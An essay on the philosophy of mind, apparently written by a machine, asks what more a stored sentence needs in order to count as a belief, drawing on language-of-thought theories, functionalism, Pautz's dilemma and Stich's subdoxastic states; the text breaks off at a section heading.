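# When a Stored Sentence Counts as a Belief

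## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude a person has toward anything she takes to be true. This includes ordinary facts as well as creeds and convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. At any given moment a person is thinking about few of her beliefs, and the rest seem to be stored in memory. But storing a sentence isn't enough for believing it, since many things store sentences without believing them. Philosophers disagree about what else a stored sentence needs to count as a belief, and some doubt that belief requires stored sentences at all.

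A stored sentence is a lasting item in a brain, a document or a machine that states something and remains available for later use. "Giraffes are mammals" could be stored on a slip of paper in a drawer, in a parrot trained to say it, in a row of a zoo's database with "giraffe" in one column and "mammal" in the next, or in the memory of a woman who learned it at school. Of these four, only the woman plainly believes that giraffes are mammals.

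Hardly anyone would say that the drawer has a belief. People might be a little more inclined to say it of the database, since they do say that a computer "knows" an address. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compared encyclopedias with the language models of the time. He allowed that an encyclopedia stores or contains knowledge, but held that saying Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi lies south of Rwanda is a figure of speech. In a later note, *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”*, Shanahan (2024) rejected the reading of his paper as a reductionist thesis and placed it in a project on the use and misuse of words. His test is whether we still want to apply a word to a thing once we have learned more about it. After an engineer explains the zoo's table and the query that searches it, saying that the database "believes" something adds little. That matches the ordinary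 verdict, though it does not tell us which feature of the woman makes her case different.

### Content and attitude

Most contemporary philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is someone's stance toward a proposition, reported in the form "S A that P", where S names the person, A names the attitude, and P is a sentence expressing the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of Ahmed, who hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and Yifeng, who doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years. The words after "that" give the content, which is what the hope or belief represents as being the case. The verb gives the attitude, which is how the person holds that content.

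Content and attitude vary independently. *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* (Stich, 1983) gives an example: John believes that we have turned the corner on inflation, Maggie doubts it, and the speaker wishes it were true. The truth of a content doesn't determine anyone's attitude to it either. Los Angeles lies east of Reno, which surprises most people, and we can't infer from that fact whether any particular person believes it. Attitudes also differ in what counts as a mistake. It is a mistake to believe something false, but not to want something that isn't the case.

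The words on the slip of paper therefore supply at most a content, and adding more words would not supply the attitude. If someone writes "it is true that" in front of "giraffes are mammals", the result is a longer sentence that a reader can still believe, doubt, or suppose for the sake of argument. The attitude must come from the relation between the sentence and its holder. Some philosophers use the term "belief box" for whatever role a mental sentence must play to count as believed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the metaphor only distinguishes believing from attitudes such as supposing and imagining, and does not explain where the difference comes from.

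### Memory as a warehouse

The woman goes on believing that giraffes are mammals while she sleeps. Philosophers call this a standing (or dispositional) belief. When the thought comes to mind and she uses it, perhaps while reading a sign at the zoo, she has the belief occurrently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a standing belief to a runner's ability: "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is in bed, as long as she would run one under some conditions. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, points out that some writers reserve "occurrent" for conscious beliefs, while others apply it to any active belief, including one that guides a shopper to the market without crossing her mind. The disagreement matters little here, because the puzzling cases of stored sentences all concern standing belief. A slip in a drawer looks uncomfortably like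 a standing belief because it stays there, ready for anyone who wants it.

The comparison comes naturally from the everyday picture of memory as a warehouse. A person learns a fact, and a representation of it stays in memory until something calls it up. In the encyclopedia entry's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for several days, and then tells their daughter during a video about molluscs. On this picture, the standing belief is the stored item, and the occurrent belief is the same item retrieved for use.

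There are decent reasons to like this picture. It explains Kai's remark by something that was in Kai all along. It also gives a simpler account of what happens between uses of a belief. In Frise's example, a person puts a phone in her pocket and reaches for it an hour later. She believed at both times that it was there, and it is easier to suppose that the belief lasted the hour than that it vanished and formed again. Daniel Dennett, a critic of the picture, suggests another source of its appeal in Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box*. We think we understand how sentences store information, so a brain with a "big library of sentences" seems like something we could understand too.

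Both the picture and the doubts about it are very old. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), Locke called memory "the Store-house of our Ideas" but then withdrew most of the claim. He held that ideas are perceptions, and that a perception exists only while someone is having it. To say that an idea is in the memory therefore means only that the mind has the power to revive it, and while nobody is thinking of the idea, it is "actually no where".

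Frise collects further objections from modern psychology. Information changes as it enters memory. Much of it is lost, and people tend to keep the gist, interpreted in light of what they already remember. The information changes again as it settles into long-term memory, and again when it is recalled. For instance, people who have studied a list of related words become more likely to misremember the word for their common theme as being on the list. Whether a person endorses what she recalls depends on how confident she feels at that moment, so memory alone doesn't guarantee endorsement. Frise concludes that if believing requires a matching representation in storage, people have no stored beliefs. His case is weakest for well-memorized facts, which he grants may persist unchanged, and "giraffes are mammals" may well be one of them.

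Even if human memory preserved everything exactly, that would not be enough to make a stored sentence a belief, since a drawer also preserves the sentences put in it. Nor would it be enough for the sentences to be inside the skull, as Stich shows by imagining a tiny screen in someone's head. If the screen held only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, its owner would have a great many sentences in her head, but nobody would conclude that they were her beliefs.

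### What storage may leave out

A stored sentence can fall short of belief in at least three ways. It may mean nothing to its holder, the holder may not take it to be true, or it may be unconnected to anything else the holder thinks.

The parrot is the standard example of speech that means nothing to the speaker. A thermostat responds reliably to cold, and a trained parrot can respond as reliably with a word, but the philosopher Brandom says such responses "mean nothing to them, though they can mean something to us". A person who reports that it is cold has the concept of cold and applies it to the weather. Understanding can also come by degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that Robert Stalnaker developed from one of Dennett's, in which a small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" with hardly any idea of what a doctor is, and gradually grows into an adult who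 fully understands the fact. Stalnaker suggests that at some point in between, it is right to say the child half believes it.

The shape of a stored sentence does not settle what it means to its holder, either. Stich imagines that everyone has a screen in the head displaying sentences that function as beliefs. On the screen of Otto, a German speaker, "It's raining" appears whenever it begins to snow. Otto never opens his umbrella when that sentence appears, but he does when "It's snowing" appears. His screen also contains "Rain is white". To express the belief that goes with "It's raining", he says "Es schneit", the German for "it's snowing". When "It's raining" appears, then, Otto clearly believes that it is snowing, whatever the sentence would mean on our screens. So even someone who could read every sentence on his screen would have to find out how Otto uses them to know what he believes.

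A person can understand a sentence without believing it. An actor may memorize the line "giraffes are reptiles", understand every word, and say it on cue for a month without thinking it true. Shanahan compares the statement that Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon with the statement that Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire. Readers treat the first as a fact about the world and the second as a fact about a novel, yet a table could store both in the same format. People can even reason with a sentence regularly without believing it. Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists often accept a theory as an adequate basis for research, and build on it every day, without thinking it literally true.

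Missing links are harder to illustrate without taking sides. Suppose a pupil has learned "giraffes are mammals" for a quiz and affirms it sincerely. He also knows that mammals feed their young on milk, but it never occurs to him that giraffes do, and he notices nothing odd when someone tells him that giraffe calves get no milk. Dennett would say that the pupil doesn't believe giraffes are mammals. He holds that beliefs "come in systems" and that a person could become fixated on a sentence, as a parrot might, without believing it. Philosophers call views of this kind holism. Others would say that the pupil has the belief but reasons badly with it.

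One of these shortcomings can occur without the other. A programmer could link the zoo's row to another row recording that mammals produce milk, and have the software return "giraffes produce milk" on request. The database would then have a link that the pupil lacks, but it would still be doubtful whether the rows meant anything to it. The shortcomings may also overlap. *Coherentism in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes concept holism, the thesis that possessing one concept requires possessing others. For example, nobody can have the concept of assassination without the concepts of killing and death. If the thesis is right, a sentence with no links to anything else would mean nothing to its holder, so a holder who lacked the links would also lack understanding.

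Accounts of belief differ over which of these shortcomings matter and whether belief requires a stored item at all. Philosophers who take beliefs to be sentences in the mind agree that the sentence must not only be present but also be apt for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that believing is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that the generalizations governing how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relation it is. Many functionalists emphasize a state's causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects, whatever the state is made of. Dispositionalists ask whether the person is prepared to act and react as though giraffes were mammals, and regard the stored item as incidental. The four cases do not decide between these accounts, since each account can explain why the woman believes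 and the drawer does not.

### Connection, consistency and justification

An isolated sentence is easy to confuse with one that contradicts others. A set of sentences is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and connected if its members also bear on one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a set that is consistent but not connected: Joan is sitting, 2 + 2 = 4, and tomorrow is Wednesday. None of these sentences supports or explains another, and the set is neither coherent nor incoherent.

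An isolated sentence can thus be consistent with everything else its holder believes. If the holder has no other opinions on the subject, there is nothing for the sentence to contradict. The quiz pupil's problem is that he does nothing with the sentence, and resolving contradictions among his other beliefs would not fix that.

Connection in this sense also depends on what happens in the holder. If we add a second slip to the drawer, reading "mammals feed their young on milk", the two slips together entail that giraffes feed their young on milk. The drawer is still no closer to having a belief, because nothing in it draws that conclusion.

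Complete consistency would be too strict a requirement for belief. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, reports Robert Fogelin's remark that probably no human being's beliefs are all consistent. If a state had to belong to a wholly consistent set to count as a belief, then on Fogelin's estimate probably nobody would believe anything. Hauptli also reports Christopher Cherniak's calculation of how hard consistency would be to check. A truth table for 138 independent statements has 2<sup>138</sup> rows, and an ideal computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need twenty billion years to finish. Requiring only some connection to other beliefs is a much weaker demand.

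The word "coherence" causes another confusion, because coherentism in epistemology is a theory of what justifies beliefs, not of what makes something a belief. It holds that beliefs are justified by the way they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes Donald Davidson's version, on which nothing counts as a reason for a belief "except another belief". A paranoid person's suspicions may be unjustified and still be beliefs. Someone could also reject coherentism and still maintain that a sentence with no links to anything is not a belief.

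Frise discusses a case from Alvin Goldman that separates the two issues. Ichabod formed a belief ten years ago on excellent evidence. He has since forgotten all of that evidence and acquired no more, but he affirms the belief without hesitation whenever the matter comes up. Epistemologists have argued at length over what, if anything, justifies Ichabod now. Frise observes that neither side said precisely what having a belief requires.

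## Beliefs as sentences held in the mind

In the 1970s Jerry Fodor and Hartry Field proposed that having a belief requires having a sentence in one's head that means what one believes. Crane points out in *The Language of Thought* that supporters intend this literally. They hold that the inner items have a grammar and a meaning, as written sentences do, though nobody expects to find letters in the brain. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich compares them to the cassettes of recorded books he played on his commute, which carried sentences that no one could read by looking at the tape.

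The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states the analysis in two parts, which come to this:

> A person believes that p if and only if there is some inner sentence S such that (a) S means that p, and (b) the person stands in the belief relation to S.

Part (a) supplies the content and part (b) supplies the attitude. Part (b) depends on how her mind uses the sentence in inference and planning, and the "belief box" stands for that use. Someone who desires that p has a sentence with the same meaning in her "desire box", which means her mind uses it differently. Fodor left the details to psychology. Part (a) needs a separate theory, and in Fodor's theory the meaning of an inner word depends on its connections to the world, regardless of what else the thinker believes.

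On this view, storing a sentence was never meant to be enough for believing it. Stich illustrates this by extending his example of an imaginary screen in the head. Suppose the screen always displays exactly the sentences its owner believes. When an elephant walks into view, "there is an elephant in front of me" appears, and when the elephant leaves, the sentence disappears. Suppose also that surgeons could remove the screen without changing anything the owner does or thinks. Stich says we would then regard the sentences as a by-product of the beliefs. To make the sentences the things believed, he adds a device that scans the screen, finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and writes "Sven loves pasta". If covering "Sven is an Italian" stops the new sentence from appearing, the sentences are functioning as beliefs.

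### The case for inner sentences

People can believe an indefinitely large number of things, most of which they have never considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples that elephants despise bowling and that 245 + 382 = 627. Philosophers call this the productivity of thought. If beliefs had no parts, a person would need an entirely new state for each new belief. But if they are built from parts, she can form a new belief by recombining parts she already has, just as a speaker makes a new sentence from familiar words.

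Thought is also systematic, in that someone who can think one thing can normally think certain others. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, even if she has no inclination to. A creature could be built for which this was false. It might have one state that detects whether P is true and another that detects whether P and Q are both true, and the two states might have no more in common than two unrelated warning lights. Humans don't seem to be like that, and if their thoughts are built from shared parts, that would explain why.

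Fodor and his allies also argue from the way beliefs cause actions. Sven wants to visit New Zealand and believes he must get a visa to go, so he comes to want a visa. Stich observes that the subject matter hardly affects the pattern. A desire to do A, together with a belief that doing A requires doing B, tends to produce a desire to do B. If the belief and the desire are sentences, a mechanism can follow this pattern by responding to their form alone. Digital computers do roughly this, so we know a physical device can.

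Inner sentences would also explain why a true belief report can become false when it refers to the same person in a different way. Suppose David believes that Bart is a spy, and Bart is the president of Yale. It doesn't follow that David believes the president of Yale is a spy. Likewise, if someone has written "Bart is a spy" on a blackboard, it doesn't follow that anyone has written "the president of Yale is a spy" there. On the Fodor–Field view, both inferences fail because the sentences differ, even though they concern the same man. Stich warns that this explanation works easily only while we pretend that everyone's inner sentences are in English. Field tentatively followed Gilbert Harman in supposing that people think in their own public language, which leaves it unclear what to say about babies and dogs. Fodor supposed that the whole species shares an innate code. His supporters then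 need to say what meaning-preserving relation links an English sentence to a sentence in the code.

These arguments are claims about the best explanation, not proofs, and they weaken if something other than sentences explains the same facts.

### Sentences and maps

Maps can also explain some of the features of thought used to argue for mental sentences. They are systematic, since a map that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. They are also productive, since there is no limit to the arrangements a mapmaker can draw. So systematicity and productivity are evidence that the mind uses representations whose parts can be rearranged, but they don't favour sentences over maps.

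A change to a map affects more than a change to a list of sentences. If a mapmaker moves a mountain five kilometres north, its distance from the coast changes at once, and so does the direction a hiker must take from the mountain to the oasis. If someone edits "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to read "20 km", every other sentence on the list stays the same, and the thinker has to work out the consequences one at a time. People often seem to take in such a change without this work, which counts in favour of maps. But people also fail to adjust their other opinions, and end up holding an old one that conflicts with a new one. This is easy to explain with a list of sentences, but with maps it seems to require several conflicting maps and some account of how the mind relates them.

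Sentences also express vague and logically complex beliefs better than maps do. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open the number and shape of the lakes, which is hard to do on a map. There is also no obvious way to draw the belief that if Plácido Domingo doesn't sing, then either Gustavo Dudamel will conduct or the concert will be cancelled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the negation of a map is not a map. Many cognitive scientists conclude that the mind uses several formats, and Fodor himself allowed for images alongside sentences. That view seems sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem of the drawer. A map in a drawer is no more a belief than a slip of paper is, so anyone who prefers maps still has to explain part (b).

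### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Most people who know that there are eight planets also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. No one has room to store a separate sentence for each of these beliefs, though a single map of the solar system might cover them all.

Defenders of inner sentences usually respond by dividing beliefs into explicit and implicit ones. A person explicitly believes something if a representation with that content is in her belief box. She implicitly believes it if she believes it without having such a representation there. Dennett proposed that implicit beliefs are those a person could quickly derive from her explicit ones. For example, someone with "There are eight planets" in her belief box can quickly infer that there are fewer than nine.

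But swiftness comes in degrees. It takes a little longer to see that the number of planets is less than the square root of 529, and much longer to see that this number divides 1,736 evenly. At some point we stop saying that the person believed it all along and start saying that she worked it out. The proposal doesn't specify that point, as Field and William Lycan recognized. I doubt this is a serious defect, because our ordinary use of "believes" has no precise boundary here either, and a theory that drew one would probably draw it in the wrong place.

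Fodor's own response was more drastic: he restricted the analysis to core cases, in which a belief causes something in a train of thought. You believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but until someone raises the question, the belief does nothing, so the theory doesn't require a sentence for it. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". With this restriction, "if and only if" no longer covers everything we ordinarily call a belief. Fodor accepted that, as he wanted states that resemble ordinary beliefs closely enough to support a science.

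A chess program is a harder case, because an item it doesn't store seems to affect how it plays. In a 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett reported one program designer's remark about a rival program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet no line of the program contained anything like it. The habit emerged from many specific strategies working together. The program also couldn't swiftly derive "get the queen out early" from anything it did contain, so this doesn't qualify as an implicit belief on Dennett's proposal.

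Fodor replied by separating representations from the rules for handling them. The program represents positions on the board and perhaps some rules for moving pieces, but it never consults a rule about bringing the queen out early. In the same way, a person can reason from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" without having a sentence in her head that states the rule. This seems right about the program, since few people would say that it literally believes anything, and "it tends to bring its queen out early" describes it just as well.

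The reply is harder to defend when applied to people. A player might have separate habits that together lead her to bring her queen out early. If she is also surprised when a strong opponent doesn't do the same, and advises beginners to do it, it is hard to deny that she believes in early queen moves, even if no sentence to that effect was in her head before she gave the advice. A defender of inner sentences can insist that she formed the belief only when she spoke. If he grants that she had it earlier because she acted as a believer would, he is attributing the belief on the basis of her behaviour, not a stored sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a risk of collapsing into dispositionalism.

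### Stored but out of reach

Conversely, a person can have a sentence in memory and be unable to use it. The blog post *Do Beliefs Exist?* (2008) describes a man who has memorized an entire phone book in alphabetical order. He can quickly give John Smith's number, 555-5555, but if he is given only the number, he is unlikely to find the name in a reasonable time. According to the post, which credits the general point to Robert Stalnaker, it is misleading to say the man believes that 555-5555 belongs to John Smith. But he clearly believes that John Smith's number is 555-5555, which is the same fact.

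Real memories behave like this on a smaller scale. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who can say at once that Beatrice Ogden is the person in apartment 23-H, but struggles when asked who lives in 23-H. If we say simply that he believes she lives there, we predict that he can do both, and if we say that he doesn't, we predict that he can do neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a person by a table that pairs each kind of prompt with the information she can use in response to it. The same approach explains why people who know how to spell "dreamt" can struggle to name an English word that ends in "mt".

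So being stored doesn't guarantee being accessible, or the reverse. "Fewer than 9 planets" is accessible though it was never stored, while the phone-book man has stored an entry that he can't retrieve when given the number. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers, who may care that a book ships quickly but not whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand.

This is evidence against the simple picture on which any sentence in the box is ready for any purpose, but I don't think it is evidence against inner sentences as such. The obvious explanation of the phone-book man's trouble is that his entries are ordered by name, and that is an explanation in terms of what he has stored and how. His case does show that part (b) can't be all or nothing. A sentence may be available for only some of the uses that make up the belief relation, so the theory needs an account of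 how many are enough.

### Pautz's dilemma

Fodor said little about what puts a sentence in the belief box. Pautz, in *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, argues that no answer will work. A liberal account requires only that some inner sentences typically combine to cause the actions that would satisfy the "desire" sentences if the "belief" sentences were true. A chimpanzee that uses a stick to fish for termites meets this condition, and since Fodor thought such animals have beliefs, he needs some condition about as weak. A restrictive account adds requirements, for example that a sentence can't be in the belief box if it flatly contradicts the person's experience.

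Pautz tests the liberal account on an early human without language. Experimenters show her two colour chips. Pressing a button gets her cheese if the colours differ and a shock if they match. When she sees a red chip and a green one, she presses the button. Her inner sentences mean "the colours are different" and "if I press when they are different, I get cheese". On a later trial, a malfunction replaces these with "the colours are the same" and "if I press when they are the same, I get cheese". Her experience is unchanged, and the two errors cancel out, so she still presses the button and would behave as before under any circumstances. But the altered sentences still combine with her desire for cheese to cause the pressing, so the liberal account implies that she now believes red and green look the same. Pautz calls this secret scrambling and thinks we simply know it is false.

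One problem for the restrictive account is the case of someone happily eating ice cream. For ten seconds, a glitch replaces her inner sentence "this tastes sweet and good" with "this tastes bitter and disgusting", and a matching sentence replaces her desire for something sweet. A rule against contradicting experience keeps the bitter sentence out of her belief box. But the box contains no other sentence about the taste, so she has no belief about it for those ten seconds. A similar rule against perverse desires means that she doesn't want the ice cream either. Pautz calls this loss of belief and desire "secret losing". He adds that rules this strict would also exclude real beliefs, since people often believe things against their evidence.

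He applies the same reasoning to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who hold that believers feel discomfort when they meet contrary evidence. If this discomfort is necessary for belief, wholly dispassionate believers are impossible. If the requirement holds only when everything is working normally, it doesn't exclude the scrambled sentences, because they result from a malfunction.

The colour case in the dilemma needs more scrambling than Pautz mentions. The woman has presumably also learned that pressing when the colours match brings a shock. If the stored sentence for this stays unchanged, then together with "the colours are the same" it should make her expect a shock and hesitate. So the malfunction has to reverse that sentence too, along with anything else that could affect what she would do. Pautz can stipulate all of this, but then the inner word for "same" does everything the word for "different"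 used to do. Arguably, the two words have swapped meanings and her beliefs haven't changed.

Pautz blocks this by assuming that inner words keep their meanings when they are temporarily misused. This is reasonable, since people do misapply words without changing the words' meanings. If someone with a delusion believes that a lifeless object is alive, for example, we take her to be wrong about the object. But most of her uses of "alive" stay the same. A defender could accept that meanings survive local errors and deny that they survive a complete exchange of roles. Pautz replies that this moves toward the holism Fodor rejected, and that it is unclear how such a theory would handle error. He is right that Fodor couldn't give this defense, but someone who accepts the two-part analysis without Fodor's theory of meaning could.

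Fodor would probably have accepted secret scrambling. He welcomed the conclusion that people can believe things that are "arbitrarily mad", and he thought common sense was wrong about much else concerning belief. He could defend this because, as Stich notes, most defenders of inner sentences offer a hypothesis about what beliefs are, not an account of our ordinary concept. Secret losing seems to me the worse result for them. On their view, the woman eats eagerly during those ten seconds with neither a belief nor a desire about the ice cream, yet explaining actions by beliefs and desires was a large part of the case for inner sentences. Pautz prefers a theory on which what people believe depends on their experiences and dispositions and on which public sentences they accept. He grants that his argument doesn't touch the weaker claim that inner sentences exist and help to explain behaviour.

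Pautz's remaining case involves no exchange of meanings. A hunter-gatherer has no words for large numbers, but whenever exactly 117 things are behind his head, a detector in his brain produces the inner sentence "there are 117 things behind my head". This combines with another inner sentence, "when there are 117 things behind my head I will scratch my ear", and he scratches his ear. He has no experience of what is behind him and no idea why he is scratching. The liberal account still implies that he believes there are 117 things there. It could avoid this by requiring that the sentence also lead him to others it supports, such as "there are more than four things behind me", but Pautz notes that Fodor, who firmly opposed holism, would never have accepted that requirement.

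## Belief as a causal role, and stored information that lacks it

Fodor left open what puts a sentence in the belief box. Functionalists try to answer this by appealing to the state's causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea by comparing a cube with a hard drive. A thing is a cube because of its shape, but a hard drive can be plastic or steel, and can use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as a computer can put it into states that affect what it later sends back.

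Functionalism grew out of the failure of behaviourism, which had tried to translate talk about beliefs into talk about dispositions to behave. On that view, believing it will rain would amount to a disposition to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the counterexample of Gene, who believes it is going to rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. His belief leads to action only in combination with his desires and other beliefs. In 1968 David Armstrong still described a mental state mainly by the behaviour it causes, as a state of the person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", though he added that some such states are also apt to result from certain stimuli. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, quotes this formula and also includes a state's connections to other mental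 states in its causal role.

### The four links

Functionalists often endorse the theory without saying which causes and effects they mean, but four recur in their work. Two of these are causes of belief, namely perception and inference. Suppose the woman who believes that giraffes are mammals visits the zoo. If she watches a calf drink from its mother in good light, she will typically come to believe that the calf is drinking. If she then reflects that giraffes are mammals and that all mammals produce milk, she will typically come to believe that giraffes produce milk, unless she was already committed to denying it.

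The other two links concern a belief's effects. If she wants to see the calf feed again and believes that coming back at noon would let her, she will typically form the intention to come back then, unless she wants something else more. If her son asks whether giraffes are mammals, she will typically say that they are, unless she has a reason to hide her opinion. A philosopher who defined belief by these two links alone would be a dispositionalist.

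Loar's *Mind and meaning* (1981) gives an unusually detailed account of the role, based more on perception and action than on inference and assertion. Loar wanted to explain what words mean in terms of what their speakers think, so he had little use for a definition of belief based on what the believer would say, since that already relies on the meanings of words. Giving assertion a small part also allows babies and animals, which assert nothing, to have beliefs.

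### Lewis's way out of the circle

The link between belief and action involves desire, and a matching account of desire would have to refer to belief, so each definition would depend on the other. Lewis shows how to avoid this with a detective story. A detective tells the company in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. He describes what each of them did, including that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they understand that X, Y and Z are whoever did all this. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, respectively, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

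Lewis treats mental words as though they were the detective's names. His method is easiest to follow on a theory much too small to be true:

Raindrops in plain view typically cause the belief that it is raining. A soaking typically causes the desire to stay dry. Together, that belief and desire typically cause a person to put up an umbrella.

The next step is to join the clauses into one sentence and put a variable in place of each mental term:

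> There are states x and y such that visible raindrops typically cause x, getting soaked typically causes y, and x and y together typically cause a person to open an umbrella.

Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who invented the technique. It contains no mental words, only words for weather, umbrellas and causes. The definition follows from it:

> The belief that it is raining is x, and the desire to stay dry is y, where (x, y) is the only pair of states for which all this is true.

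The two states still depend on each other, but this isn't a problem. The equations x + y = 5 and x − y = 1 each contain both unknowns, yet they have exactly one solution, x = 3 and y = 2. Similarly, someone could search a brain for the pair of states (x, y) without already knowing which states were beliefs. If neuroscientists found that a certain neural state was x, it would follow that this state is the belief that it is raining. A different state might play the same role in another species, so some functionalists prefer to identify the belief with the property of having some state that plays the role, which members of both species could share.

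For the real theory, Lewis would collect the platitudes about how mental states interact with stimuli, behaviour and one another, counting only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. The definition requires only that most of them be true. He suggests that belief is a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in centigrade is a single relation between objects and numbers, so he doesn't need separate clauses for each of the countless things a person might believe. The theory replaces "believes" with a variable for a relation, and its clauses cover every proposition at once.

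The toy theory shows why the list has to be long. Suppose a patio umbrella has a motor and two switches. One sensor closes the first switch when it detects raindrops, another closes the second when the cushions are soaked, and the motor puts the umbrella up when both switches are closed. The switches fit the definition, but no one would say the umbrella has a belief and a desire. Adding clauses about inference and speech would rule it out, since its first switch has nothing to do with either. Even the full list of platitudes might not rule out everything that lacks a mind. Ned Block suggested that the economy of Bolivia might satisfy it.

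Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's method eliminates the mental terms but keeps the input and output terms, so what counts as having beliefs depends largely on how the theory describes stimuli and behaviour. If the outputs are impulses in human motor nerves, a Martian with a different nervous system can't believe anything. If they are specified loosely enough to include the Martian, something like Bolivia may also count as having beliefs.

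### Attitude, content, and a doubt about both

In the toy theory, each mental term picked out a state and already included its content, such as "that it is raining." The general version has to relate a person to the right proposition, and it isn't obvious that causes and effects can do that. A modest functionalist would use the causal role to explain only the attitude, as in the two-part analysis of mental sentences, and would leave the content to a separate theory of meaning. A more ambitious functionalist would use the role to explain both. On this view, called conceptual role semantics, a state is the belief that P because its causal relations to other states mirror P's logical and evidential relations to other propositions.

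Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth is a problem for the ambitious version. On this imaginary planet, the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A woman there and her counterpart on Earth might reason in exactly the same way with the word "water", yet many philosophers think their beliefs would be about different substances. If so, what goes on inside the two women doesn't determine the content of their beliefs. A functionalist could reply that the causal role extends into the world and includes the actual stuff in the rivers among its inputs.

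Ruth Millikan and David Papineau raised a more basic doubt. A belief represents how things are, and it is hard to see how a state could represent anything outside the thinker just by having a place in a network of causes. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them downward, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Fred Dretske and others say that such a system represents the direction of safe water because its function is to indicate that direction. But its function seems to depend at least partly on its past, for instance on how it helped earlier bacteria survive. If an exact copy of one of these bacteria formed by chance, its magnets would have all the same causes and effects from then on, but no such past. On Millikan's approach, two states could therefore have the same causal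 role but different functions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three responses. Functionalists can deny that history matters to representation, as Gilbert Harman did. They can say that the role makes a state a representation without fully determining what it represents, which means giving up functionalism as a complete theory of belief. Or they can read "typically caused" broadly enough to include what caused such states in the believer's childhood, or in her ancestors. The second response gives up little that matters to the problem of the stored sentence, because a causal role can still explain what makes a sentence believed even if its meaning comes from elsewhere.

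### Information that shapes beliefs without being believed

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, drew attention to states that have part of a belief's causal role but seem not to be beliefs. A person doesn't infer everything she believes from other beliefs. On one common view, when she sees a pig a few metres away, she simply comes to believe that there is a pig nearby. Some process in her head must have produced that belief. Stich calls the states in such processes subdoxastic ("below belief"), meaning that they are part of a belief's immediate causal history but are not beliefs themselves.

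Stich's first example is a speaker who has had no lessons in grammar. After seeing a few examples, such a speaker can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones with impressive consistency. He believes his verdicts, but he can't say how he reached them. Presumably stored information about the grammar of his language guides him. Stich supposes for the sake of argument that this information takes the form of rules, though he suspects it doesn't.

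The second comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed each of a viewer's eyes a pattern of random black and white dots on a 100-by-100 grid. If the two patterns were identical, the viewer saw no depth. If a section of one pattern was shifted sideways, that section seemed to float in front of the rest when the shift was toward the nose and to lie behind it when the shift was toward the ears. Viewers reported the depth but did not know what produced it. Yet some state in the visual system must have recorded the disparity, the difference in position between the two retinal images.

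In the third example, E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a young woman that were identical except that one had been retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph. They couldn't explain why, and most couldn't point to any difference between the pictures, even though something in the men had registered the larger pupils.

In each case, a state carries information and helps produce a belief. Stich thinks the state is plainly not a belief itself, and he looks for the features of belief that it lacks.

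One mark of belief is access to consciousness. When someone asks a normal adult about something she believes, she will generally say that it is so, provided that she understands the question and wants to cooperate. Even if she keeps quiet, the question will generally bring the thought to mind. People have no such access to the rules of their grammar. Stich remarks that linguists would find it far easier to write grammars if they did. Nor can anyone report the disparity between her retinal images, since her awareness begins with the apparent depth.

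The case of the pupils is less clear. If an experimenter asks whether one pair is larger, some of the men may look again and notice that it is. This resembles asking a woman for her mother's maiden name when her mind is on other things, and she believed the answer all along. Stich replies that the question about the pupils prompts these men to form a new belief, perhaps with help from the state that had already registered their size. Access alone can't support this reply, because these men do give the right answer when asked, so Stich relies on his other criterion.

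### Inferential integration

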